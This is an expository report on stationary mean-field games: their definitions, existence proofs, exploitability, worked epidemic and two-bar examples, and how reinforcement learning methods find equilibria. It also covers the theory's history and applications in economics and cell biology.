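# Stationary mean-field games: equilibria of very large populations and how reinforcement learning finds them

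## Games with too many players to follow one by one

A mean-field game models a very large number of identical agents, each pursuing its own reward in an environment made up mostly of the other agents. Typical examples are drivers choosing roads and people deciding whether to go out during an epidemic. The model tracks only a rule of behaviour that all agents share and the distribution of the population over the states an agent can be in, such as the share of drivers on each road. In a stationary mean-field game, neither changes with time, so the share of drivers on each road stays constant even as individual drivers move. A solution is a rule and a distribution such that the rule is the best reply to the distribution, and a population following the rule reproduces the distribution.

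Many algorithms for finding such solutions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour using the rewards it collects. Both the games and the algorithms build on the single-agent problem.

### One agent deciding alone

The standard model of one agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes its state, picks an action, collects the reward and moves to a random next state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less. Discounting keeps this infinite sum finite.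 With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, it cannot exceed 10.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. When P and r do not depend on time, a single agent with finitely many states and actions can do as well with a stationary policy that never randomises as with any other policy, as Guo and Laurière (2026) explain in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*. This is not always true when there are other agents.

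Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy from then on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards. The best achievable Q-function, written Q∗, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q∗(s′, a′)

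The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. Since Q∗ appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation, and one can solve it by starting with any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly using the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge. An agent that knows Q∗ behaves optimally by taking an action with the highest value in every state. To evaluate a given policy, one replaces the maximum with the average over the actions that policy would take.

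All this assumes that the agent knows P and r. Reinforcement learning does without that knowledge and works from experience. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimates and, after each step, nudges one entry towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a small step size. If the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 4 to 4.15. The estimates converge to Q∗ under suitable conditions, one of which is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including actions that currently look bad.

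A policy-gradient step directly adjusts the policy's parameters, which are often the weights of a neural network. The agent samples an action, estimates the reward that follows, and shifts the parameters in the direction that raises that action's log-probability, by an amount proportional to the estimate. This makes actions that turn out well more likely. When a learned Q-function supplies the estimate, the method is called actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the Q-function as the critic.

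### Several agents at once

Once there is a second agent, the best policy is no longer well defined, because what is best for one agent depends on what the other does. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a strategy and no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs (Nash, 1950, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*).

A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In Guo and Laurière's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both confess; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both confess and serve three years. An equilibrium also need not be unique. If the suspects instead get three years when their choices match and five when they differ, both "everyone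 confesses" and "everyone stays silent" are equilibria. Both points also hold for games with huge populations. Finding the best collective outcome is a separate problem, known as mean-field control.

In a game that unfolds over time, each player has a state, and the other players' states and actions affect its rewards and transitions. If the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In an equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal in the decision process that the other players' policies create.

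In general, a player's best action depends on every player's state, so its policy must be a function of the joint state. N players with S states each have S^N joint states. Ten states and twenty players already give 10^20, far too many for a table of Q-values, and each further player multiplies the number by ten. In *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010) raise this problem with Markov perfect equilibrium, the standard solution concept for such games in economics, in which every strategy depends on the current state of all players. They also object that as the number of firms in a market grows, it becomes hard to believe that each firm tracks exactly what every other firm is doing, a problem that faster computers would not solve.

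### Replacing the crowd by a distribution

Mean-field games avoid following each player by using two properties that many large populations have, at least roughly. The agents are identical, meaning that they share the same transition probabilities and reward function. They are also anonymous, meaning that what happens to one agent depends on the others only through the fraction of them in each state. For example, a driver crossing a bridge is affected by how many cars are on it, but not by whose they are.

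Anonymity alone shrinks the problem, because only the number of agents in each state matters. There are 10^20 ways to place twenty named agents in ten states, but only 10,015,005 different head counts. For a thousand agents, however, there are about 3 × 10^21 head counts, so a policy that responds to the exact head count is again infeasible.

The key step is to let N go to infinity. One agent that changes state shifts the fractions by only 1/N, so its influence on the crowd vanishes. Random differences between agents also average out. If each of 10,000 agents is infected with probability one half, independently of the rest, the infected share typically strays from 50% by about half a percentage point; for a million agents, it strays by a tenth of that. In the limit, the distribution is no longer random, and no single agent can change it. This list of fractions is called the mean-field state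 μ. An agent that knows μ learns nothing useful from watching its neighbours, so its policy needs only its own state as input. Since all agents are alike, it is enough to study one representative agent facing μ, whose decision problem has S states instead of S^N.

Each player is like a price taker in economics. A household deciding how much to save treats the interest rate as given, although its own savings affect the rate a little. Guo and Laurière similarly describe a pedestrian crossing a busy square, who predicts how the crowd will move and plans around it without expecting the crowd to move differently in response.

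A small epidemic model from the same monograph shows how these pieces interact. An agent is either susceptible or infected, and at each step it either socialises or keeps its distance. A susceptible agent who socialises catches the disease with probability w · μ(I), where μ(I) is the infected share of the population; one who keeps its distance stays healthy. An infected agent recovers with probability p. Each step of illness subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and each step of distancing subtracts c. The values used here are w = 0.8, p = 0.3, c = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

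If the infected share of the population stays fixed at 20%, socialising carries a 0.16 risk of infection per step. Solving the two-state Bellman equation shows that being susceptible is worth about 1.95 more than being infected. The expected loss from socialising is therefore 0.9 × 0.16 × 1.95, or about 0.28, which is less than the 0.5 penalty for distancing, so the agent should socialise. With 60% infected, the same calculation gives an expected loss of about 0.58, so the agent should distance.

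But the infected share depends on what everyone does. If all susceptible agents go out, an epidemic settles at 62.5% infected, and staying at home is then better. If they all stay at home, the disease dies away, and going out is better. Apart from the case with no infection, the only equilibrium has about 51% of the population infected. At that level, the two actions are worth the same to a susceptible agent, and the infected share holds steady if susceptible agents go out about 77% of the time. So the equilibrium policy randomises, even though an agent facing a fixed μ never needs to. One agent's problem is now easy, but it is hard to find a μ that the agents' own responses reproduce.

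The averaging argument requires the random shocks to each agent to be independent. Adlakha and colleagues assume this, which rules out shocks that hit everybody together, such as a recession, because these do not average out however many firms there are. Some models do allow such shocks, called common noise, but then the distribution stays random even in the limit. The argument also requires that no agent be too large. If one firm can keep growing until it dominates a market, its rivals need to track that firm as well as the average. Adlakha and colleagues connect this condition to diminishing returns to growth, which tend to keep a market fragmented and therefore well described by a mean-field model. Under suitable conditions, the equilibrium of the infinite game is an approximate equilibrium of the finite one, with an error that shrinks as N grows.

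### Where the theory came from

Economists worked with infinite populations long before the term "mean-field game" existed. Robert Aumann published a model of markets with a continuum of traders in 1964. Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to games with a continuum of players, each individually negligible. It also showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Andreu Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) reformulated the model by replacing the function that assigns a strategy to each player with a distribution, which is close to how mean-field games treat a population today.

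These were games with a single round of decisions. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal added time in 1988 with what they called anonymous sequential games. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the population's distribution evolves without randomness. *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 1989) extended the proof to populations that face common shocks. In 1992 Hugo Hopenhayn used the idea to study how firms enter, grow and leave an industry, with each firm optimising against a long-run average distribution of its competitors. He called the solution a "stationary equilibrium".

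The modern theory dates from 2006, when two groups developed it independently. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering, where wireless power control was one of the motivating problems. In their games, any one agent has a negligible effect on another, but the mass of agents has a large one. In their method, which they named Nash certainty equivalence, they guess the effect of the mass, compute each agent's optimal response to it, and then compute the mass effect that these responses produce. They look for a guess that matches the effect it produces. They modeled this on the physics of large particle systems, in which a typical particle moves under the average force of all the others, and that average in turn depends on how a typical particle moves. The problem becomes a game because agents, unlike particles, plan ahead.

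The other group was Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, who named mean-field games by analogy with statistical mechanics. Their first note, *Jeux à champ moyen. I. Le cas stationnaire* (Lasry and Lions, 2006), covers the stationary case. It starts from Nash equilibria among N players in long-run problems, derives the limiting equations as N goes to infinity, and proves general uniqueness results. Their survey *Mean field games* (2007) presents three examples from economics and finance in which each player responds to aggregate information generated by the actions of all players. Both groups worked in continuous time, where the equilibrium is described by coupled differential equations. The version with discrete time and finitely many states, which is the natural one for reinforcement learning, followed in 2010.

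Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, note that mean-field games are technically more convenient than the older continuum games. The older approach gives every player a label, such as a real number between 0 and 1, and then has to define a separate random event for each of uncountably many players, which takes delicate measure theory. A mean-field game avoids this because it needs only one representative player and one distribution, both of which a computer can store.

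### Two meanings of "learning"

Much of the recent work on these games is about learning, and Laurière and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the word. In game theory, players learn by adjusting their behaviour round after round in response to what the others have been doing, and the theorist asks whether play settles down and at which equilibrium. In machine learning, a program learns when its performance improves with data.

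Either kind of learning can happen without the other. Someone who knows P and r exactly can compute the best policy against the current distribution, work out the distribution that this policy leads to, and repeat. This is learning in the first sense, and it requires no data. An agent that runs Q-learning while μ stays fixed learns from samples, but the agents aren't adjusting to one another. Reinforcement learning for mean-field games usually combines the two. An outer procedure revises the policy and the distribution in turn, and an inner one estimates from samples the quantities required for those revisions. The rounds of adjustment may be entirely simulated, so they need not describe how any real population reaches its equilibrium.

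Such a method can therefore fail in two ways. The adjustment may cycle even when every calculation is exact, as it might in the epidemic example, or it may be sound but the estimates too noisy for it to work. More data reduces the noise but does not stop the cycling.

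## What a stationary equilibrium is

Judging whether such a method has worked requires an exact definition of a solution and a measure of how far a candidate falls short of it. Both are defined using three maps. BR maps a population to the best policies against it, Γ moves a population forward by one step, and M maps a policy to the populations that stay unchanged under it.

### The game and its maps

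A stationary mean-field game consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, μ), a reward function r(s, a, μ) and a discount factor γ. It differs from a Markov decision process only in the extra argument μ, which gives the fraction of the population in each state. The population can make a state more or less attractive through r, and it can change where an action leads through P, as when a traffic jam slows a driver down.

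Fixing μ leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, called the induced decision problem. An agent that follows policy π in it expects a total reward of

J(π; μ) = E[r(s₀, a₀, μ) + γ · r(s₁, a₁, μ) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂, μ) + …]

The initial state s₀ is drawn at random from μ. Laurière and colleagues stress that this starting distribution is part of the solution and is not specified in advance. The representative agent is a typical member of a population whose distribution has already stopped changing.

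The best-response map BR(μ) gives the set of policies that maximise J(π; μ). There can be more than one, because when several actions are equally good, any way of randomising between them is also optimal. In *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, Neumann (2019) proves that in continuous-time games the optimal stationary policies are exactly the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones. To find them all, one therefore has to compare only the deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many.

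The one-step population update Γ(μ, π) is the distribution one step later if everyone follows π:

Γ(μ, π)(s′) = Σ μ(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. Each term is the share of agents who are in state s, choose action a, and then move to s′ according to P, so the sum is the total share arriving in s′.

The population map M(π) is the set of distributions μ that this update leaves unchanged, which are the solutions of μ = Γ(μ, π). Individual agents can keep moving, like the drivers in the traffic example, as long as equal numbers enter and leave each state. For any division of the states into two groups, equal numbers must also cross in each direction. Neumann calls this the cut criterion and uses it to simplify the search for equilibria.

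When P does not depend on μ, finding M(π) means solving a set of linear equations, which has exactly one solution if agents following π can get from any state to any other. When P does depend on μ, the distribution is both the population that moves and an influence on how it moves, so the equation is no longer linear and can have several solutions. The standard example is a disease that spreads only by contact. Nobody can catch it if nobody has it, so an infected share of zero is stationary under every policy, but a lasting epidemic may also be stationary under the same policy. Much of the literature avoids this problem by assuming that each policy has a single stationary distribution.

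### Two conditions and a measure of failure

A stationary equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that satisfies two conditions:

- Optimality: π ∈ BR(μ), so no agent can do better than π when the population is at μ.
- Consistency: μ ∈ M(π), so a population at μ stays there when everyone follows π.

Neumann defines the equilibrium as a policy together with a distribution because one policy can have several stationary distributions, and several optimal policies can produce the same distribution.

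*When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) calls the consistency condition "stability". The word can mislead, because the condition does not imply that a population pushed away from μ will return to it.

Most candidates that an algorithm produces are not exact equilibria, so it helps to measure how badly they fail. Exploitability does this. If μ^π is the stationary distribution under π, then

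Exploitability(π) = max J(π′; μ^π) − J(π; μ^π)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. This is the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to π. The population stays at μ^π during the deviation. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when (π, μ^π) is an equilibrium. It has the same units as the total reward, so a value of 0.1 may be negligible in one game and large in another.

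### Why an equilibrium exists

A stationary equilibrium exists whenever P and r vary continuously with μ. Neumann proves this in continuous time, under a slightly stronger condition on the transitions, and *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) contains a similar proof for a related class of games. Both proofs rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Guo and Laurière also use for finite-horizon games.

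More elementary fixed-point theorems need a function that gives one answer for each μ and varies continuously, and best responses don't meet these conditions. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the best response is unique for every μ and varies continuously, it must be the same policy for every μ. This is because a unique best response is deterministic, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and a continuous function cannot jump between them. So in any game where the crowd affects what an agent should do, there is some μ at which the agent is indifferent between two actions, and the best response can be completely different on either side of that μ.

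Kakutani's theorem covers this case because it applies to maps that return a set of points. Suppose the map takes each point of a closed, bounded and convex region to a non-empty convex subset of that region and has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if the pairs (μₙ, xₙ) converge to (μ, x), and each xₙ lies in the image of μₙ, then x lies in the image of μ. Under these conditions, some point lies in its own image.

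For a mean-field game, the region is the set of all distributions over states. Neumann's map takes a distribution μ, finds every policy that is optimal against it, and returns every distribution x that is stationary under one of these policies while the transition probabilities stay frozen at P(· | ·, ·, μ). The theorem's conditions hold for the following reasons:

- The image is non-empty, because the induced decision problem has an optimal policy and every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution.
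- The image is convex. This is easiest to see with the quantities z(s, a) = x(s) · π(a | s), the share of agents that are in state s and take action a. Stationarity is a linear equation in z, and optimality just requires z to be zero for every suboptimal action. The average of two solutions is therefore also a solution.
- The graph is closed, because P and r are continuous in μ. An action that is optimal all along a converging sequence of distributions is still optimal in the limit.

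The theorem then gives a μ that lies in its own image. This means that some policy is optimal against μ and that μ is stationary under this policy when the transition probabilities are computed at μ. The policy and μ therefore form an equilibrium.

Without continuity, there may be no equilibrium. For example, agents might choose each evening between two bars. Bar A gives a payoff of 1 if less than half of the population is there and 0 otherwise, while bar B always gives ½. Everyone prefers A when less than half of the population is there and B otherwise, so no split is an equilibrium. If A's payoff instead fell continuously from 1 to 0 as it filled up, both bars would give ½ at some split, and that split would be an equilibrium.

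The proof gives no method for finding the equilibrium, and it does not show that a population would reach it. *Dynamic Population Games* points out that a game can have a unique stationary equilibrium that the population never reaches from some starting points. The simplest example has two states, and every agent must move to the other state at every step. The only stationary distribution has half the agents in each state, but a population that starts with a 60–40 split alternates between 60–40 and 40–60 forever.

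### An epidemic worked through

The test games of Magnino and colleagues include an epidemic with more activity levels than the one in the previous section. At each step, a susceptible agent picks a level of social activity u from 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and catches the disease with probability 0.5 · u · m, where m is the infected share of the population. An infected agent recovers with probability 0.1. Agents earn u per step and lose 5 for every step of illness. Magnino and colleagues look for equilibria numerically, but the calculations below were done by hand for this report, with γ = 0.9.

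Infected agents are simple. Their activity does not affect their recovery, so they choose u = 1 and get 1 − 5 = −4 per step. Writing V(S) and V(I) for the values of being susceptible and infected, the Bellman equations are

V(S) = max [u + 0.9 · (V(S) − 0.5 · u · m · (V(S) − V(I)))]

V(I) = −4 + 0.9 · (0.1 · V(S) + 0.9 · V(I))

The expression in the first maximum is a straight line in u, with slope 1 − 0.45 · m · (V(S) − V(I)). If the slope is positive, full activity is best. If it is negative, complete isolation is best. If it is zero, all five levels are equally good, and the first equation reduces to V(S) = 0.9 · V(S), so V(S) = 0. The second then gives V(I) = −4/0.19, or about −21.05. Putting these values into the slope shows that it is zero at

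m = 0.19/1.8 ≈ 0.106

Susceptible agents are therefore indifferent when about 10.6% of the population is infected. Below that share they should choose u = 1, and above it u = 0.

That settles optimality. For consistency, the cut criterion requires as many recoveries as new infections. If ū is the mean activity of susceptible agents, this means

0.1 · m = (1 − m) · 0.5 · ū · m

Either m = 0, or one can divide by m and get ū = 0.2/(1 − m).

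Neumann's recipe for finding every equilibrium is to divide the possible distributions according to which actions are optimal, and then to look for stationary distributions within each part. Here there are three parts:

- Below 10.6%, everyone chooses u = 1. This policy has two stationary distributions, m = 0 and m = 0.8, and only m = 0 is below 10.6%. It is an equilibrium in which nobody is ill and everyone is fully active.
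- Above 10.6%, everyone chooses u = 0. The only stationary distribution is then m = 0, which is not above 10.6%, so there is no equilibrium here.
- At 10.6%, every policy for susceptible agents is optimal, and consistency requires a mean activity of 0.2/(1 − 0.106), or about 0.224. This is an equilibrium with a lasting epidemic.

None of the five levels equals 0.224, so in the second equilibrium susceptible agents must randomise. They could choose u = 1 about 22.4% of the time and u = 0 otherwise, or u = ¼ about 89.4% of the time and u = 0 otherwise. Infinitely many policies have a mean of 0.224, and each forms an equilibrium with the same distribution. These policies also leave m = 0 unchanged, but they are not optimal there, because full activity is strictly better when nobody is ill.

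At each step in this equilibrium, slightly more than 1% of the population falls ill and the same share recovers. An illness lasts 10 steps on average, and a healthy spell about 85.

Agents do much better in the equilibrium without the disease. When an agent behaves like everyone else in a stationary population, its expected reward is the same at every step, so its expected total discounted reward is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. This total is 1/0.1 = 10 without the disease and about −2.2 with the lasting epidemic. If mean activity in the epidemic were 0.2 instead of 0.224, the disease would eventually die out, and an agent's total from then on would be 2 at that level of activity. But no agent has a reason to hold back that far, because almost all the benefit goes to others.

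### Measuring exploitability in the epidemic

Suppose that everyone always chooses u = 1 and that the epidemic has settled at m = 0.8. The average reward per step is 1 − 5 × 0.8 = −3, so an agent that conforms gets −30.0 in total. The best deviation is to stay at home whenever susceptible. A deviating agent starts infected with probability 0.8, because its initial state is drawn from μ. Its expected total reward is −21.05 if it starts infected and 0 if it starts susceptible, since a susceptible agent that stays at home never falls ill. Overall, it expects 0.8 × (−21.05), or about −16.8, so the exploitability is about 13.2. The deviator's chance of being infected falls towards zero, while the population's infected share stays at 80%.

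The same calculation works for other policies. Where a policy has two stationary distributions, the table uses the one with a lasting epidemic.

| Activity of susceptible agents | Infected share | Total reward from conforming | Total reward from best deviation | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −30.0 | −16.8 | 13.2 |
| ¾ | 73.3% | −27.3 | −15.4 | 11.9 |
| ½ | 60% | −22.0 | −12.6 | 9.4 |
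| ¼ | 20% | −6.0 | −4.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.224 on average | 10.6% | −2.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Exploitability measures the incentive to deviate, not the distance to an equilibrium. A small change in policy, raising activity from 0.224 to 0.25, nearly doubles the infected share. In the last row, complete isolation has removed the disease, so the best deviation is to go out as much as possible.

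The policy "always u = 1" has several stationary distributions, and its exploitability depends on which one is used. It is 13.2 at m = 0.8 and zero at m = 0. Magnino and colleagues define exploitability under the assumption that each policy has only one stationary distribution, but their epidemic game violates this assumption. In such a game, exploitability is a function of the pair (π, μ), so a program that reports one number for a policy implicitly uses a particular μ.

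A program often makes this choice by applying Γ repeatedly from some starting distribution. If everyone is fully active and 1% of the population is infected at the start, the infected share reaches 78% within 20 steps and settles at 80%. The process leads to m = 0 only if no one is infected at the start. The disease-free equilibrium meets both conditions of the definition, but even the smallest outbreak would move the population away from it.

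### The effect of patience

The discount factor γ affects which distribution is an equilibrium. Susceptible agents in the epidemic are indifferent at m = (1 − 0.9γ)/(2γ), so the lasting epidemic has 55% infected when γ = 0.5 and 10.6% when γ = 0.9. Patient agents give more weight to the long illness that may follow one evening out, so a lower risk is enough to keep them at home.

As γ approaches 1, the share approaches 5%. The share is also 5% in what Laurière and colleagues call the ergodic setting, where agents maximise their long-run average reward without discounting. They expect that, in general, the equilibrium of the discounted game approaches that of the ergodic game as γ goes to 1.

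They describe another variant for cases where the starting point matters. It keeps a given initial distribution and replaces the stationary μ with a weighted average of the distributions the population passes through, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t on step t. Agents can still use a stationary policy because they respond to this single average over the whole path.

### Several equilibria

The epidemic has two equilibria because its transitions depend on the population. A game can also have more than one equilibrium when only its rewards depend on the population. Magnino and colleagues describe a beach with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, and bars at positions 2 and 4. Agents can stay or move one position per step. They receive a small penalty for moving, a larger one for each step of distance from the nearest bar, and a bonus proportional to the number of agents around them.

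With one set of values from their tests, the bonus is 60 times the share of the population at the agent's position, the distance penalty is 15 per position and the penalty for moving is 0.5. If everyone is at the bar at position 2, each agent gets 60 per step by staying. The bar at position 4 is just as good but empty, so an agent who went there would get 0, and nobody leaves. The same is true if everyone is at position 4, so there are at least two equilibria.

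Magnino and colleagues state that there are exactly two equilibria, each with the whole population at one of the bars, when the bonus is much larger than the distance cost, which is much larger than the cost of moving. That seems too few if movement has no random component, because if everyone stood at position 3, between the bars, each agent would get 60 − 15 = 45 per step, far more than the 0 at an empty bar.

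Guo and Laurière give a similar example of a herd of animals that are safest together. When several places are equally good, the herd can gather at any of them.

The number of equilibria can also depend on the strength of one incentive. In a model by Neumann, consumers choose between two mobile phone providers, and each provider becomes more useful as its market share grows. Switching is costly, and consumers occasionally switch by accident. Neumann shows that this game can have one to five stationary equilibria. Suppose the providers are equally good, deliberate switching happens at rate 1, accidental switching happens at rate 0.1, and the discount rate is also 0.1. If trying to switch costs 3 per unit of time, Neumann's formulas give five equilibria, in which the first provider has about 9%, 27%, 50%, 73% or 91% of the market. If it costs 9, nobody switches on purpose, and the only equilibrium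 is an even split.

Uniqueness requires further assumptions. One is that the combined effect of best response and population update is a contraction. Another is monotonicity, which roughly means that crowding makes a state less attractive. The two-bar game violates monotonicity because its agents seek company.

Exploitability is zero at every equilibrium, so it cannot distinguish between them when a game has several. In tests by Magnino and colleagues on the two-bar game, online mirror descent, which builds its policy from accumulated action values, found a different equilibrium from a particle swarm, which searches many candidate policies at once. Magnino and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers show the policy and distribution an algorithm finds, as well as the exploitability.

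## Why look for a solution that does not change with time

A stationary equilibrium describes a population that has already settled down, but not how it got there, which can take a long time in an epidemic or a young industry. A time-varying equilibrium also describes this path. It starts from a given distribution m₀ and consists of a policy πₜ and a distribution μₜ for each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …. The policies must be optimal for an agent facing these distributions, and a population that starts at m₀ and follows the policies must pass through these distributions.

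A stationary equilibrium is a special case of a time-varying one. *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria via Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025) notes that if the population starts at μ, repeating the same π and μ at every step gives a time-varying equilibrium. From any other starting point, the solution usually changes with time.

### Why the best policy depends on time

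Even when P and r are the same at every step, the reward for taking action a in state s changes while the population is still moving. Laurière and colleagues explain that this is because the reward, r(s, a, μₜ), depends on the population distribution μₜ.

In the epidemic from the previous section, suppose that 1% of the population is infected at the start and that everyone is always fully active. The infected share rises towards 80%, reaching 9.7% at step 7 and 13.1% at step 8. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knows this path should, while susceptible, be fully active through step 7 and stay at home from step 8 on. A stationary policy cannot do this, because it has to treat a susceptible agent the same way at every step.

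This is not yet an equilibrium. If everyone stayed at home from step 8, the infected share would fall by a tenth at each step, and going out would soon be worthwhile again. In an equilibrium, the path that agents expect must be the one their reactions produce.

### How much smaller the stationary problem is

Take a game with 100 states and 5 actions, and compare the stationary problem with a time-varying one that lasts 1,000 steps:

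| | Stationary | Time-varying |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the policy table | 500 | 500,000 |
| Distributions to find | 1 | 1,000 |
| Numbers in those distributions | 100 | 100,000 |

The difference matters most when an agent has to learn from experience. One run of 1,000 steps visits each entry of the stationary table twice on average, but reaches only one in 500 entries of the time-varying table.

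A stationary solution saves less computing time when P and r are known. For each guess of the distributions, the time-varying decision problem then takes one backward sweep through the 1,000 steps. The stationary problem takes repeated sweeps over the same 100 states, and reducing the initial error by a factor of 100 can take 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99.

The equations also have a different structure. A time-varying equilibrium satisfies

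Vₜ(s) = max [r(s, a, μₜ) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, μₜ) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

μₜ₊₁ = Γ(μₜ, πₜ), with μ₀ = m₀

where πₜ uses only actions that attain the maximum. The first equation runs backward, because the value of a state today depends on its value tomorrow. The second runs forward from the initial distribution. Neither can be solved alone, since the backward sweep needs all the distributions and the forward sweep needs all the policies. With an infinite horizon, there is not even a last step from which to start the backward sweep.

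The stationary problem has no time subscripts, so there is only one value function and one distribution, which must satisfy μ = Γ(μ, π). Neumann gives this as a main reason for studying stationary equilibria, since the unknown distribution is a list of S numbers instead of a function of time. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) similarly adopts an infinite horizon because it makes stationary equilibria a natural and often more tractable solution.

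*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Mean Field Games* (Mishra, Vasal and Vishwanath, 2020) splits the time-varying equations into one small fixed-point problem per step and solves them backward in time, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of steps. But each step requires a policy for every distribution the population might have, so the method restricts the distributions to a grid. With 100 states, even a grid that allows only multiples of 10% has about 4 × 10^13 points.

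### Long-run questions in economics

For many economic questions, the path over time does not matter much. In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) study industries in which firms can enter, leave and invest to raise their quality level. In the standard solution, a firm's policy depends on how many competitors are at each level. They estimate that storing this policy for just 20 firms and 40 levels would take more than 20 million gigabytes. There are about 2.8 × 10^15 ways to distribute the firms over the levels, so storing eight bytes for each takes about 22 million gigabytes.

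Weintraub and colleagues instead use the oblivious equilibrium, in which each firm considers only its own quality level and the long-run average state of the industry. As in mean-field games, luck averages out across many firms, so the industry changes little. The investment policy then needs only one entry per quality level, however many firms there are. They mention a study of research spending in the Korean electric motor industry that used this method and would have been impossible with the exact method. The stationary equilibrium of Adlakha and colleagues is the counterpart for infinitely many firms.

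Weintraub and colleagues also suggest that an oblivious strategy may describe real behaviour better than the exact solution does. If following every competitor is expensive and adds little profit, a firm may be better off not trying.

The industry's initial state affects the years just after a change in policy, but not long-run averages such as average investment. *Nonstationary Oblivious Equilibrium* therefore extends oblivious equilibrium to firms that know the state of the industry at the start but do not update this knowledge afterwards. Each firm plans for the path it expects the industry to follow, so its strategy changes with time.

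### A current use in cell biology

Kato and Kobayashi (2026), in *Chemotactic aggregation as cue-mediated adaptation toward Nash equilibrium*, also use limited memory to justify stationarity. They model cells that gather by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical they release. They assume that each cell optimises a stationary policy against a stationary distribution, because a policy that changes with time would be hard for simple organisms to learn and memorise.

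The cells live on the nodes of a branching tree. Company is good for them up to a point, after which crowding reduces the reward. They also pay a cost for departing from their spontaneous random movement p, and the best policy against a fixed distribution is therefore

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) · exp(βγ · V(s′))

where V is the optimal value function and β is larger when steering is cheaper. A cell cannot compute V from what it senses locally, since V depends on conditions far away. In the model, the chemical stores an estimate of it. Each cell compares the local concentration with a target based on its immediate reward and the concentrations nearby, and then releases or removes some of the chemical to narrow the gap. This amounts to a Bellman update carried out by the whole population. When both the cells and the chemical stop changing, the result is close to a stationary equilibrium, provided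 that the chemical diffuses slowly enough.

Kato and Kobayashi ran 1,000 simulations for each strength of the incentive to gather. With a weak incentive, the cells spread out evenly. With a moderate one, they formed a few groups near the dead ends of the tree, and in some runs they earned more than 60% of the highest total reward the researchers could find. A stronger incentive split them into more groups without raising this percentage, and sometimes lowered it.

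The cells tended to do better when they adjusted the chemical slowly. In two runs with the same rewards and initial state, fast adjustment led to scattered groups by step 160, while adjustment at a hundredth of that rate led to a single connected group after about 36,000 steps. The equilibrium conditions alone therefore cannot predict which pattern will form.

All the evidence comes from simulation. In the continuous limit, the equations have the same form as the Keller–Segel models that biologists use for aggregation. This makes it plausible that real cells approach such equilibria, but the study does not test whether they do.

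### Do populations settle down?

A stationary equilibrium is more convincing as a prediction if populations approach it from other starting points. Neumann cites a 2013 proof by Gomes and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, every time-varying equilibrium of a finite-state game converges to the stationary one. Neumann also cites two models with local convergence, where the population approaches the stationary equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. In one, workers choose between two sectors of the labour market, and in the other, scientists choose between two paradigms.

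When the game has a fixed end, the typical result is the turnpike property: the population spends most of its time near the stationary state, much as drivers on a long trip spend most of it on the motorway. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), a survey, gives the following bound on the distance from the stationary solution at time t in a game of length T:

distance ≤ C · (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

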